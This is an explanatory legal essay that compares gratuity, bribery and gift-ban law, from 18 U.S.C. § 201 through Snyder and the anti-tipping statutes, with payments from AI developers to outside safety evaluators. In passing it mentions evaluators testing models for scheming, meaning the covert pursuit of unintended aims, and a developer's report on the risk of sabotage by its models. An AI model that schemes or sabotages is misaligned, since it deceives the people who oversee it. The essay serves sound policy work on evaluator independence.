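# Gratuity and bribery law as a model for rules on payments from AI developers to outside evaluators

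## Bribes, gratuities and the outside evaluation of AI systems

A gratuity is a benefit that someone gives as thanks or a reward for a decision or service, without an agreement to exchange one for the other. In the United States, a diner may tip a waiter, but a contractor may not give a gratuity to the federal official who approved its contract, even if the official approved it on the merits and expected nothing. Companies that build advanced AI now let outsiders test their systems, and some of those outsiders depend on the companies for money or access. Whether the law should treat these outside testers more like the waiter or the official is an open question.

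Suppose a paving company wants a federal contract. If it promises an official $5,000 for approving its bid, the money is a bribe, which is a benefit given or promised to influence a future decision. The bargain, money for approval, is the quid pro quo. If the company promises nothing, wins the contract and then sends the official $5,000 in thanks, the money is a gratuity.

Whether a payment comes before or after the official act doesn't reliably show whether it is a bribe or a gratuity. A company that strikes the deal in March and pays in June, after the approval, has still paid a bribe, because the timing of the agreement is what matters, as the majority explained in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Snyder v. United States* (2024). A gratuity can also come early. Justice Scalia (1999), in *United States v. Sun-Diamond Growers of California*, pointed out that it may reward an act the official has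 already decided on but not yet performed. The same distinction applies to private employees. Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Criminal Resource Manual*, a bank's loan officer takes a bribe by letting a borrower think that good treatment depends on a payment, and takes a gratuity by accepting something the officer knows is a reward for the loan.

A gift ban goes further than either rule. It forbids people in certain jobs to accept benefits from certain givers, usually with an exception for small gifts (federal officials may take gifts worth $20 or less per occasion). The Congressional Research Service explains in *The Receipt of Gifts by Federal Employees in the Executive Branch* that such rules apply even where nobody sought a favour or had a particular official act in mind. An official who accepted a watch from the paving company would therefore break the ban whatever the company's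 reason for sending it.

Real payments are often harder to classify than the paving company's. In 2013 the city of Portage, Indiana, bought five trash trucks from a local dealer for about $1.1 million. The next year the dealer sent the mayor, James Snyder, a cheque for $13,000. Federal prosecutors considered it a gratuity, while Snyder said it was a consulting fee. The U.S. Supreme Court overturned his conviction because the statute prosecutors had used, which applies to state and local officials, forbids bribes but not gratuities for past acts. The Court did not need to decide what the cheque was for. With AI evaluators, the question of what a payment is for comes up all the time, because a single payment can combine a fee for honest work with a reward for a welcome answer.

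### Why a thank-you can be an offence

A waiter's tip seems harmless because diners are paying for their own dinner and can taste the result. If the tip buys quicker refills, hardly anyone else loses. But restaurant owners once complained that a tip could buy a customer an extra-large portion at the restaurant's expense. From 1909, several states made it an offence to tip private service workers, though the last of these laws was gone by 1926. The serious form of what the owners complained about is commercial bribery, which means secretly paying a private employee or agent to favour the payer against the interest of the person the agent serves.

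An official is always in the position of that employee, spending other people's money and deciding on behalf of people who cannot watch each decision. Taxpayers who see a new road rarely see the losing bids, and they have no way to tell whether the official chose the winner for its price or because the bidder treated the official well.

One objection to restricting gratuities is that a payment that arrives after an honest decision cannot have changed that decision. The majority in *Snyder* made a similar argument. It reasoned that bribes can corrupt the official act, while many gratuities are commonplace, such as a family's holiday tip to the mail carrier or an end-of-year gift basket for a child's teacher.

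The usual argument against gratuities is that the official will make further decisions. Suppose an official approves a paving contract in March and receives a watch from the company in April. In June, that company and a rival that has never sent a gift both bid for the next road. Nobody has made an offer, but the official now knows that approving the first company's bid tends to bring a gift and approving the rival's does not, so the watch can influence the second decision as a promise would. The U.S. Department of Justice made the general point in its 1998 brief in *United States v. Sun-Diamond Growers*: when an official has continuing power over a company's affairs, the company gains from keeping that official well disposed, whatever happens in any single matter. The Supreme Court rejected the department's broad reading of the gratuity statute, but its ruling concerned the words Congress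 had used and did not refute the department's account of why regulated companies give gifts.

A gratuity can influence an official without the official noticing. Welling's 2013 law review article, *Reviving the Federal Crime of Gratuities*, collects the reasons that judges and drafters have given for the offence. Roswell Perkins, who drafted the federal statute, saw harms ranging from "natural gratitude to economic dependence". Two appeals courts, in 1965 and 1978, worried about conscious or unconscious favouritism, and held that the danger exists even when neither side intends anything corrupt. Another reason is that some gratuities are bribes whose bargain the prosecutor cannot prove, and the gratuity offence does not require a bargain. The last reason is appearance. People who learn that a contractor thanked an official with money will trust the next contract less, with good reason, because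 they cannot check it.

These reasons apply only weakly to a mail carrier, who has little discretion and will deliver the letters anyway. They apply most strongly when the same person repeatedly judges the same giver, out of sight of the people affected. Procurement officers fit this description quite well, and so does much AI evaluation.

### What AI evaluators do

Here, a developer is a company that builds AI models and whose systems or practices someone else is assessing. An evaluator is an outside person or body that tests those systems or reviews the developer's claims about their safety. Some evaluators are nonprofits or companies, such as METR, which measures how well models carry out AI research on their own, and Apollo Research, which looks for scheming, a model's covert pursuit of aims its developers did not intend. Others are government bodies, such as the UK AI Security Institute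 and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body of AI developers. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) gives the developers' own account of outside evaluation and lists three functions. In confirmation, the evaluator checks the developer's findings. If a developer reports that its model falls just short of a dangerous level of skill, the evaluator may rerun the same tests, or ask whether a quiz on laboratory protocols really measures the ability to make a biological weapon. In robustness work, the evaluator brings its own methods, which can include attacking the model's safeguards as a malicious user would. In supplementation, the outsider helps with the developer's own testing. For example, a developer without a biosecurity specialist may hire one to help design its internal tests.

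That last function matters for any rule about payment. A specialist who helps a developer build its tests is working for the developer, and a fee for that work is no more problematic than a fee to an architect. The fee becomes a problem when the same person is later cited as independent support for the claim that the model is safe.

Buck, who writes on the forum LessWrong and works at the research group Redwood, makes a second useful distinction, between generating facts and analysing evidence. An evaluator generates a fact when it measures how often a model helps with a cyberattack. METR analysed evidence when it reviewed a report by the developer Anthropic on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models, judging whether the company's evidence supported its conclusion. Buck also separates assessments based on public evidence from those that turn private evidence into a public conclusion, where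 the reader learns the verdict but not the facts behind it. Outsiders need public evidence to redo the reasoning and catch an evaluator who went easy. Without it, they are in the taxpayer's position and must rely on the evaluator's integrity.

Deeper assessments are mostly of this private kind. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) argues that they have to be, because many details that bear on safety are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. It describes an audit as a systematic examination by a qualified party that gives assurance that stated information is accurate or that an organization meets applicable standards. An auditor, then, is an evaluator that checks a developer against a stated standard, usually with access to non-public information. Some proposals would have governments license or approve private auditors of this type, called independent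 verification organizations (IVOs), to certify developers. An embedded evaluator works inside the developer, with access close to that of an employee. The term refers to the evaluator's position and access, so an embedded evaluator may or may not be doing an audit.

Brundage and colleagues name users, policymakers, investors and insurers as groups that rely on the results of outside evaluations. A hospital or government agency that wants to use a model cannot test it from scratch, but it can use an outside assessment shared with others. An insurer that cannot price the risk of an AI system may refuse to cover it.

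Developers can benefit from letting outsiders evaluate their systems. An evaluator may find a fault before it causes an expensive incident, and government testers in Britain and the United States have found safety problems that developers then fixed before release. A good assessment also helps a developer win over cautious customers and compete for public contracts, and it may serve as evidence of reasonable care if someone sues. But most of these commercial benefits depend on the assessment being favourable, so a developer can want honest testing in general and still have a strong interest in a lenient assessment of a model it is about to sell.

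### The analogy and where it is weak

The case for borrowing from the law on officials is that evaluators, like officials, make judgments that the public relies on but mostly cannot check. Evaluators also assess successive models from the same few developers, so a reward for one report can influence the next. Much of the work calls for discretion, and a small shift in which tests they run, how hard they push, or whether they write "concerning" or "worth monitoring" would leave no trace.

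Staff of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation are federal employees, so the federal gift rules already apply to them without any need for analogy. But Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments could do most of the auditing themselves, because agencies struggle to hire and keep specialists and to match the industry's pace. They favour having private bodies do the auditing under government oversight, in which case most evaluators would hold no public office.

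The main difficulty with the analogy is that evaluators depend on developers in a way that officials don't depend on people who give them gifts. An official who returns a contractor's gift still has a tax-funded salary and the legal power to demand documents from the contractor. Most evaluators have no such salary, and they can examine an unreleased model only if the developer lets them, so banning everything they receive from developers might leave no evaluation at all. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, participation was voluntary, evaluators relied on the companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for funding, and developers could heavily influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication. The Frontier Model Forum, writing from the developers' side, also conceded that the field still needed a sustainable way to pay for assessments.

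Access is the oddest item because evaluators need it to do their work and developers can also give it as a reward. A developer can offer an early look at its next model if it liked a report, or let the arrangement lapse if it didn't, without mentioning the report or paying any money. One reader told Buck that an evaluator that finds something seriously wrong stands to lose either its access or its integrity. Buck agreed that the tension was worrying but said that Redwood mostly escapes it, since losing its official ties to developers would be a setback but wouldn't threaten its existence. Evaluators therefore vary a lot in how much they depend on developers, and a rule that assumes the worst case would be needlessly hard on some of them.

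Commercial bribery law, unlike the law on public officials, already covers private agents, but on its plain definition it does not cover a developer that overpays its own evaluator for a lenient report. The offence consists in turning an agent against the person the agent serves, and an evaluator hired by a developer has the developer as its client. The insurers and members of the public who rely on the report are not parties to the contract.

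A rule on payments to evaluators has to specify which inducements it bars. An inducement is any benefit that could sway an evaluator, including money, gifts, equity, job offers, computing resources and continued access. Gifts such as watches and holiday hampers are easy to bar because no evaluator needs them to do the job. Equity is nearly as easy, because shares give an evaluator a direct stake in the developer's success, which a bad report might harm. Job offers are harder, because a lifetime ban would deter the small pool of people who can do this work. Many proposals therefore settle for a cooling-off period, a required gap before someone moves between an evaluator and the company it evaluates. Fees are harder still, because evaluators depend on them for their income under the auditee-pays model, in which the company being evaluated chooses and pays its evaluator. Research grants may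 be the hardest case, since outsiders can't tell whether a grant was renewed on merit or out of gratitude.

A gift ban is easier to enforce than a law against bribes or gratuities because it requires proof only that the gift changed hands. Punishing a bribe requires proof of a bargain, and punishing a gratuity requires proof of why the giver gave it. Scalia observed that Congress had written gift bans where it wanted rules that were easy to administer. One of them forbids bank examiners to take any loan or gratuity from the banks they examine, whatever its purpose, and bank examiners are about the closest equivalent to AI auditors in existing federal law. But a flat ban works best on things the recipient can do without, and evaluators need model access. Even a ban limited to gifts and money would require someone who could see the payments, and Brundage and colleagues report that evaluators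 typically work under bespoke, confidential contracts whose terms regulators and the public rarely see.

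## What statutes and court rulings say about gifts to officials and private evaluators

Under American law, a federal employee who accepts money from a developer in thanks for a favourable test result can go to prison, but an evaluator at a private laboratory who accepts the same money with the employer's approval usually breaks no law. The difference comes partly from the wording of the statutes and partly from two Supreme Court rulings that read them narrowly.

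### Bribes and gratuities to federal officials

In 1962 Congress put both offences in one section of the federal criminal code, 18 U.S.C. § 201. Subsection (b) covers bribes and subsection (c) covers gratuities. Both apply to the giver and the taker, and an official who only asks for the money still commits the offence. The table follows the wording in the U.S. Code's *Bribery of public officials and witnesses*.

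| | Bribe, § 201(b) | Gratuity, § 201(c) |
|---|---|---|
| What the giver does | Gives, offers or promises anything of value to influence an official act, or to get the official to breach a duty or help with a fraud | Gives, offers or promises anything of value "for or because of" an official act, past or future |
| What the official does | Seeks or accepts it in return for being influenced | Seeks or accepts it for or because of the act |
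| State of mind | Corrupt, with intent to influence or be influenced | No express requirement beyond the link to the act |
| Who benefits | The official, or any other person or entity | The official personally |
| Which officials | Current officials and people chosen for office | The same, plus former officials |
| Maximum penalty | 15 years in prison, a fine that can reach three times the bribe, and a possible ban from federal office | 2 years in prison and a fine |

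The word "corruptly" appears only in the bribery subsection, so in a gratuity case prosecutors don't have to show that anyone meant the gift to change a decision.

A bribe can go to anyone, so a developer bribes a federal tester if it promises to donate to the tester's favourite charity in return for a mild next report. If the developer instead makes the donation afterwards, in thanks and with no earlier deal, the gratuity subsection probably doesn't apply, because the tester has received nothing personally.

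Section 201 also has rules about witnesses, which apply to private people. They make it an offence to give a witness anything of value because of sworn testimony before a court, a congressional committee or an agency with power to take evidence. An evaluator who tells a Senate committee under oath that a model is safe, and later takes a thank-you payment from the developer for saying so, is in much the same position as an official who takes a gratuity. However, the side that calls an expert witness may pay a reasonable fee for the time the expert spends preparing an opinion and testifying. This exception is about the closest § 201 comes to the auditee-pays model, because it lets an interested party pay for an expert's opinion.

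### Salaries and small gifts

A neighbouring statute, § 209, forbids anyone other than the government to pay an executive branch employee for doing the government's work. Both the payer and the employee are liable, even if the money influenced nothing. The penalty is up to one year in prison, or up to five if the violation was wilful.

The exemptions are at least as interesting for AI evaluation as the rule. Section 209 doesn't apply to unpaid staff or to "special Government employees", who are mostly experts on short appointments. It also doesn't stop a company from continuing to pay an employee it lends to an agency under a particular statutory exchange programme, although § 208 generally bars federal staff from working on matters in which their outside employer has a financial stake.

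Severance pay is also exempt if it is paid before the recipient becomes a government employee. In *Crandon v. United States* (1990), Boeing had given executives lump sums as they left for government jobs. The Supreme Court held that § 209 does not cover such early payments, even those meant to encourage the move, according to a summary on the legal website Justia. A developer could therefore pay a researcher a large sum the week before the researcher joined a federal testing centre. The ethics rules partly address this. If the former employer decided on an unusual payment of more than $10,000 after learning of the government job, the new official must stay out of matters involving that employer for two years.

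Those ethics rules, in part 2635 of title 5 of the Code of Federal Regulations, also contain the federal gift ban. Employees may not accept gifts from people who do business with their agency, whom it regulates, or whom their own work could substantially affect. The $20 exception covers only unsolicited gifts, and no more than $50 worth a year from any one source. *Exceptions to the prohibition for acceptance of certain gifts*, in the government's online edition of its regulations (the eCFR), gives detailed examples. An employee who receives an $18 framed map and a $15 mug after a speech may keep either one but not both. Six contractor employees can't get around the limit by contributing $20 each to a $120 desk clock. Gifts from four people at the same company count together towards the $50.

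The exception does not cover cash or shares of any value. It covers a $15 gift card for a coffee chain, but not one from a credit card company, because that card works like cash. An employee of the Federal Communications Commission who is writing rules for cable companies may let a cable company pay for a trip to a job interview, but only after withdrawing from work on those rules. Breaking the gift ban leads to workplace discipline, and is a crime only if the gift also violates a criminal statute.

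### The link to a specific act

The criminal gratuity statute covers less than the gift ban because of *United States v. Sun-Diamond Growers of California*. Sun-Diamond, a trade association for fruit and nut growers, gave the Secretary of Agriculture, Mike Espy, about $5,900 worth of tennis tickets, luggage, meals and other gifts. Its members stood to gain from two matters Espy could influence, one on subsidies for marketing abroad and the other on a pesticide. The prosecution did not tie any gift to either matter. The trial judge told the jury that it was enough if Sun-Diamond had given the gifts because of Espy's position.

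The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the view that a gift is illegal merely because the recipient holds office. The statute punished gifts "for or because of any official act", and Justice Scalia thought those words would otherwise be pointless. Under the broader reading, he noted, a championship team would commit a crime by giving the president a jersey at the White House, as would a school principal by giving a visiting Secretary of Education a baseball cap. Congress and the executive branch had also already written many precise gift rules, so he argued that a criminal statute that could be either "a meat axe or a scalpel" should be read narrowly.

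Prosecutors must therefore connect the gift to a particular official act. If a developer takes a federal tester to dinner every month during a year of testing, the dinners may well make the tester friendlier, but they are a criminal gratuity only if a jury can connect them to a particular decision. The gift ban requires no such link, so *Sun-Diamond* in effect decided how much to put in the criminal law and how much to leave to workplace rules.

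An evaluation report may not count as an official act. In *McDonnell v. United States* (2016), the Supreme Court required a decision or action on a matter that is "focused and concrete", and held that arranging a meeting is not enough. Advising another official can qualify if the adviser expects the advice to form the basis of that official's decision. A federal report on whether the government should buy a model would probably meet this test. A report that goes only to the developer, to help it decide whether to release a model, is less likely to.

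Section 201(b) also treats payments for breaching an official duty as bribery, so a tester who sold a developer the questions in advance could be guilty whether or not the test led to any official decision. The law firm Quinn Emanuel reads *United States v. Paitsel*, a 2025 ruling of the federal appeals court in Washington, as considerably widening the reach of this provision. The gratuity subsection has no equivalent provision.

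### Snyder and the mayor's cheque

*Snyder v. United States* concerned 18 U.S.C. § 666, which covers people who act for state, local or tribal governments or private organizations that receive more than $10,000 a year in federal assistance. It forbids them to "corruptly" accept anything of value "intending to be influenced or rewarded" in connection with business worth $5,000 or more. The maximum sentence is 10 years. The U.S. Supreme Court took the case because four federal appeals courts had read the word "rewarded" as a ban on gratuities and two had not.

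Justice Jackson's dissent recounted the trial evidence against Snyder. As mayor, he had put an inexperienced friend in charge of the bidding for the city's trash trucks. The friend wrote the specifications to suit one dealer, Great Lakes Peterbilt, and the requirement for fast delivery meant the city gave up about $60,000 in savings. A second round of bidding helped the dealer get rid of a truck that had stood on its lot for two winters. Soon afterwards, Snyder visited the owners, told them "I need money", and asked for $15,000. They gave him $13,000. Snyder said the payment was for advice on information technology and health insurance. Employees of the dealership testified that he had never done any consulting for it, and nobody produced a contract, an invoice or a piece of work. The jury convicted him, and the judge sentenced him to 21 months.

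Six justices voted to reverse. Justice Kavanaugh's opinion gave six reasons: text, history, structure, punishment, federalism and fair notice. On text, § 666 includes the word "corruptly", which appears in the federal bribery provision but not in the federal gratuity provision. On history, Congress used language from the gratuity provision when it wrote § 666 in 1984, but two years later replaced that language with wording closer to the bribery provision. On structure, the government could not name another statute that put both offences into a single provision. On punishment, the government's reading would have exposed a school board member to 10 years in prison for a gift that could bring a Cabinet secretary only 2.

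The majority's federalism and fair notice arguments concerned the consequences of reading section 666 to cover gratuities. The section applies to about 19 million state and local officials, whose own governments already set varying limits on gifts. Colorado allows gifts under $75, and towns in Indiana have chosen limits from $50 to $300. Under the government's reading, an official who obeyed a local limit might still commit a federal crime. The government replied that it would not pursue harmless gifts, but it offered no clear way to identify them, and Justice Kavanaugh asked whether a $100 doughnut-shop gift card for a trash collector would count as harmless. The majority thought Congress had included the word "rewarded" to stop a bribe-taker from arguing that money received after the act could not have influenced it. Justice Gorsuch agreed with the result but would have said more openly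 that doubts about a criminal statute are resolved in the defendant's favour.

Jackson, joined by Justices Sotomayor and Kagan, gave "rewarded" its ordinary meaning, using the example of a $20 bill for the person who returns a lost wallet. Her account of the history seems stronger than the majority's. Congress had called the 1986 changes "technical and minor", which would be an odd description if they legalized a whole class of payments. It had also taken the new wording from § 215, a statute on bank employees, and a House report on that statute said the change limited the offence to gratuities accepted corruptly. On punishment, she noted that the 10-year maximum was already there in 1984, when everyone agrees that § 666 covered gratuities.

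She did not think people risked prosecution over gift cards and steak dinners. The law exempts ordinary salaries and fees, it applies only to business worth $5,000 or more, and in her view "corruptly" would require officials to know they were doing wrong. The gratuity prosecutions she listed involved payments such as $5,000 in cash over school contracts, or years of near-monthly payments to a United Nations official who dealt with contracts.

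For someone drafting a rule on AI evaluators, the majority's complaint about fair notice is more useful than its reading of § 666. Kavanaugh contrasted the government's vague promise with the federal ethics rules, which give dollar limits and worked examples. His objection would not apply to a rule that specified exactly what evaluators may accept.

### Courts and Congress since Snyder

The effect of *Snyder* is clearest in the prosecutions over Commonwealth Edison (ComEd), Chicago's electricity company, because two juries heard about the same scheme under different instructions. ComEd wanted help from Michael Madigan, the long-serving speaker of the Illinois House. It paid five of his associates more than $1.3 million, through intermediaries, for little or no work. One received $4,000 a month as a "subcontractor" with no written agreement, and a former ComEd vice president testified that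 this associate did no work for the money.

A jury convicted ComEd's former chief executive, Anne Pramaggiore, and a lobbyist, Michael McClain, in 2023, before *Snyder*. Prosecutors had told that jury a gratuity would be enough to convict, according to the appeals court's opinion (FindLaw). After *Snyder*, the trial judge threw out the bribery convictions because of the jury instructions but found enough evidence of an actual exchange. The judge left the convictions for conspiracy and false records in place, and the appeals court overturned those too in 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Seventh Circuit Throws Out Convictions for Two of ‘ComEd Four’*. By August, prosecutors had not decided whether to retry the two, and the judge had proposed a trial date in February 2027, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Possible ComEd 4 retrial up in the air* (2026).

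Madigan was tried after *Snyder*, and the jury convicted him even though the judge had told it that it had to find a "this for that" exchange. The appeals court upheld the verdict in *United States of America v. Michael J. Madigan* (Scudder, 2026), approving an instruction that vague hopes of a future benefit don't make a payment a bribe. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in December 2026, according to ABC News' *Supreme Court declines to review case of disgraced Illinois political leader* (2026). Madigan, whose help ComEd was buying, is in prison, while two of the people who arranged the payments may face a second trial, because the two juries had to find different things.

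Calling a payment a professional fee also does not protect it if there was a deal. Charles Cui wanted help with a Chicago building permit and offered paid legal work to Edward Burke, an alderman who also practised law. Cui was sentenced to 32 months in prison, and the court rejected his appeal in *United States of America v. Charles Cui* (St. Eve, 2026). The law firm Taft (2025) describes the law after *Snyder* as uncertain, which is fair because much now depends on how a jury interprets unwritten dealings.

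Congress could restore the gratuity offence, as the majority in *Snyder* acknowledged. Two Democrats and a Republican introduced a House bill to do so within about two months of the ruling, and three Democratic senators followed with their own, according to the Global Anticorruption Blog's *The U.S. Congress Must (and Can) Right the Supreme Court’s Wrongs*. A new version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *No Gratuities for Governing Act of 2025* (2025), reached the House Judiciary Committee in June 2025. It would punish gratuities of $1,000 or more with up to two years in prison and raise the maximum sentence for bribes under § 666 from 10 years to 15. The $1,000 floor addresses the concern about gift cards, and the two-year maximum addresses the one about the school board member. Courts were still applying *Snyder* in 2026.

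### Which evaluators the law already covers

The federal rules above cover staff of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but their application to the center's contractors is less clear. The gift ban is written for employees, but § 201 defines a public official to include a person "acting for or on behalf of the United States" in an official function. In *Dixson v. United States* (1984), the Supreme Court applied that definition to two officers of a private nonprofit because they were distributing federal housing money. The same reasoning might well cover a private laboratory that decided for a federal agency which models could go on sale, but probably not one that only sold the agency software.

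The main federal statute for an evaluator under contract to a state agency is § 666, which applies if the agency receives enough federal money and the evaluator acts on its behalf. Since *Snyder*, § 666 covers only bribes, and gratuities depend on state and local law. Some states make a gift for official conduct a felony, others a misdemeanour, and Indiana leaves gifts to local officials almost entirely to the towns. State approval alone does not make an independent verification organization the state's agent, just as a licence does not make an electrician one, so the wording of any new AI audit statute will matter a great deal.

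Most evaluators work for private bodies. Section 666 also covers some of them, because it applies to employees of private organizations that receive more than $10,000 a year in federal assistance. A nonprofit with a modest federal research grant could qualify. For other private evaluators, the relevant American law is mostly state commercial bribery law, which varies.

New York's version, which is typical, makes it a crime to give an employee or agent a benefit, without the employer's consent, in order to influence the employee's conduct in the employer's affairs. The employee is guilty only if there was an understanding that the benefit would influence that conduct. California also requires the parties to intend to injure or defraud an employer or a competitor, and it excludes amounts of $250 or less. Federal prosecutors can bring these state offences into federal court through the Travel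 Act, which covers the use of interstate travel or communications to commit certain crimes. Casemine, a legal research service, notes that some of the charges against Cui rested partly on Illinois commercial bribery law.

The offence protects only the employer, so it doesn't cover payments that the laboratory approves or takes itself. Securities law forbids companies from improperly influencing their financial auditors, but that rule doesn't cover people who test AI models.

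New Jersey and Pennsylvania have a less familiar offence that fits evaluators better. Both took it from the Model Penal Code, a set of model criminal laws that the American Law Institute published in 1962. It applies to people who present themselves to the public as being in the business of making disinterested appraisals or criticism of goods or services, and who accept a benefit to influence their conclusions. The offence doesn't require that an employer be deceived, because the wrong is done to the people who trusted the appraisal. A nonprofit laboratory might argue that it is not "in the business". The offence also doesn't cover a simple thank-you, since the benefit must be meant to influence the appraisal.

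The UK Bribery Act 2010 goes further because its coverage depends on the task rather than the employer. It covers public functions, business activities and work done in a job if a reasonable person in the United Kingdom would expect the person doing the work to act in good faith or impartially, or would consider them to be in a position of trust. An evaluator that advertises its independence would struggle to deny that people expect it to be impartial. The maximum prison sentence is 10 years.

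The Act forbids paying someone to do such work improperly or rewarding them for having done so. It also covers cases where accepting the payment is itself a breach of the expectation, so a later payment can be unlawful even if the report was honest. Conduct connected with past work counts as part of that work, so an evaluator can't avoid liability by waiting to accept payment until the report is finished. The Act applies if any part of the offence takes place in the UK, and to conduct abroad by people and companies with close ties to the UK. A company that does business there can also be liable for failing to prevent a bribe by someone acting for it, unless it had adequate procedures to stop one.

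### A $13,000 consulting fee for an evaluator

Suppose a developer receives a favourable safety report in March and pays $13,000 in April to the person or body that wrote it. The invoice is for consulting work that the recipient never did. The legal outcome depends on who received the money and whether the two sides had agreed on the payment before the report.

| Who receives the $13,000 | Agreed before the report | Thanks afterwards, with no agreement |
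|---|---|---|
| A federal employee | Bribe under § 201(b), up to 15 years | Gratuity under § 201(c), up to 2 years, if the report is an official act |
| A contractor acting for a state agency with federal funds | Bribe under § 666, up to 10 years | No offence under § 666 since *Snyder*; state and local rules vary |
| An employee of a private laboratory, behind its back | Commercial bribery in many states, and § 666 if the laboratory has enough federal funding | Usually no offence by the employee in the US; possibly one under the UK Act |
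| The private laboratory itself | Possibly an offence in New Jersey or Pennsylvania; an offence under the UK Act if the deal was for an improper report | Usually no offence in the US; possibly one under the UK Act |

Even if prosecutors can't prove that the report was an official act, the payment to the federal employee breaks the gift ban, since it is cash and 650 times the $20 limit. It may also break § 209 if a court finds that the developer was paying for work the employee had done for the government. Payment for real consulting would also be a problem, because the ethics rules forbid outside work that would force employees to withdraw from matters central to their jobs, and someone who tests a developer's models could not advise that developer and keep testing them.

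Under New York law, the developer can be guilty even when the private employee is not. If the developer secretly sends the $13,000 in the hope of a favorable report on its next model, that hope is enough to make it guilty. An employee who took the money as simple thanks is not guilty, because they had no understanding with anyone. The developer's hope would be difficult to prove, though easier if it was already negotiating the next evaluation when it paid.

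The last row matters most in practice, because developers usually deal with laboratories under contract. If the laboratory spent two weeks helping to design the developer's internal tests, $13,000 might be an ordinary fee, and no American law described above forbids it. A payment for no work looks suspicious, but after *Snyder* and the ComEd cases it is useful mainly as evidence of an earlier deal. Without such a deal, the reward itself is generally legal, though a sham invoice may still violate tax or accounting law. The UK Act might cover the reward, and a jury would have to decide whether people expect an independent evaluator to refuse money from the company it has just assessed.

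### Rules and enforcement

Portage limited the gifts its officials could take from city contractors, but the city never disciplined Snyder under those limits, and Indiana never charged him with bribery. This is a single case, and the city may have accepted his explanation that the payment was for consulting. When the Supreme Court decided his case, it based its confidence that states and towns could handle gratuities on a survey of their written rules, which can't show how often those rules are enforced.

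Counts of prosecutions are only somewhat better. *Bribery of public officials and witnesses*, from TRAC, a research group that compiles federal court and enforcement records, lists 43 prosecutions under § 201 for bribes and gratuities combined in fiscal year 2026 up to June. The federal government has roughly two million civilian employees. The figure could be low because few officials take money, few get caught, or agencies handle most cases through discipline without referring them to prosecutors.

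## The state laws against tipping, 1909 to 1926

Seven American states passed anti-tipping laws between 1909 and 1918, covering waiters, barbers, porters and other service workers. Most of the laws punished the customer as well as the worker, and people largely ignored them. A rule on payments to AI evaluators would also apply mostly to private people, so it could fail for the same reasons, unless those reasons were specific to tipping.

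### What the laws punished

Washington was the first state to outlaw tipping. The Washington State Legislature's *Criminal Code* (1909) made it a misdemeanour for an employee of a "public house or public service corporation" to ask for or accept a gratuity from a guest, and for a guest to give one. The code set no special fine for either offence, so its general limit for misdemeanours of $250 or 90 days in jail applied.

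Elsewhere, the code made bribing an employee a more serious offence, with a maximum penalty of a $1,000 fine, a year in jail, or both. Prosecutors generally had to show that the giver meant to influence how the employee handled the employer's business, or that the employee had agreed to be influenced. The legislature thus distinguished bribes from gratuities for private workers, much as Congress did for federal officials in 1962. In February 1913 the legislature abolished the tipping offence but kept the bribery offence. The Washington State Legislature's *Repealing Anti-Tipping Law* (1913) is one sentence long and gives no reason for the repeal.

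Most of the later laws also covered the employer. William Scott's *The Itching Palm* (1916), a book against tipping, reprints several of them. The Mississippi Supreme Court's opinion in *State v. Angelo* (1915) quotes the penalties in Mississippi's law. The repeal dates for Mississippi and Tennessee come from *This Day in Labor History*, a series on the politics and history blog Lawyers, Guns & Money.

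| State | In force | Worker who took the tip | Customer who gave it | Employer who allowed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | 1909–1913 | Up to $250 or 90 days in jail | Same | Not covered |
| Mississippi | 1912–1926 | Up to $50 | Up to $50 | Up to $100 per tip |
| Iowa | 1915–1919 | $5 to $25, or up to 30 days in jail | Not covered | Not covered |
| South Carolina | From 1915 | $10 to $100, or up to 30 days in jail | Same | Same |
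| Tennessee | 1915–1925 | $5 to $25 | $5 to $25 | $10 to $50 per tip |
| Georgia | From 1918 | Up to $25, 10 days in jail, or both | Same | Same |

Arkansas is missing from the table because Scott mentions its law without giving the terms. Four of the states in the table also made employers display the law or a notice about it. South Carolina required a copy in every hotel room and fined employers at least $10 for each day without one. In Tennessee, where travelling salesmen had pressed for the law, judges had to remind the grand jury about it at every court term.

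Georgia passed an anti-tipping law in 1918, but it was closer to a ban on bribes. It forbade service workers to take tips given "with the intent of influencing" their conduct in the employer's business (Georgia General Assembly, *Acts and resolutions of the General Assembly of the state of Georgia*, 1918). A customer who left a coin after an ordinary meal, hoping for nothing in return, arguably committed no offence, even though the placard on the wall had to read "Tipping Prohibited by Law". Accounts differ on whether Georgia belongs on the list of states with anti-tipping laws. *Tipping* (Sablik, 2024), an article in the economics magazine of the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, counts six states and leaves Georgia out, but its count stops at 1915.

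It is unclear when Georgia dropped its law. The federal Bureau of Labor Statistics (1927) reported that Mississippi's repeal had left Illinois as the only state with a law on tipping, which implies that Georgia had already dropped its law, unless the bureau overlooked it.

Illinois never banned tips, but it barred hotels, theatres and other businesses from renting out the right to collect them, with fines of up to $10,000. The law expressly let workers keep what customers gave them. California had a law against employers taking their workers' tips. In 1918 the court in *In Re Farb* noted that this law did not try to limit tipping, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics (1922) listed it with Iowa's among the labour laws that courts had struck down. The Illinois and California laws were meant to protect the people who received tips, so they have little bearing on gift bans.

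### Why reformers compared tips with bribes

Before 1920 many American hotels included meals in the price of a room. Waiters carried serving trays around the table, and some guests slipped them money for a better cut of meat or more food. Hotel managers mostly discouraged this as attempted bribery, according to Marc Mentzer, a human resources professor whose history of tipping Sablik draws on. If a guest gave the waiter a quarter for more beef, the hotel paid for the beef or another guest went without.

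The *Seattle Post-Intelligencer* made the same argument about Washington's law, in a passage that Lawyers, Guns & Money reprints. The newspaper considered legislation against tips "at best rather freakish" but sympathized with the aim. It argued that a waiter who treats one customer specially "will give either his employer or some other patron the worst of it".

Scott argued that if the waiter does nothing extra, the tip is wasted, because the price of the meal already includes the service. If the waiter does do something extra, Scott said, the employer or the other customers lose out. But a waiter can work faster or be more cheerful, which may not hurt anyone. Scott's only answer was that every customer had already paid for good service.

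Scott also told of a New York department store that dismissed its piano buyer for taking money to place every order with one manufacturer. He remarked that the store's owner had doubtless tipped a waiter at lunch the same day, and he thought the two payments were on precisely the same level. The payments work in the same way, but a buyer decides how to spend large sums of the employer's money, while a waiter controls portion sizes and how long customers wait. An AI evaluator's discretion is more like the buyer's.

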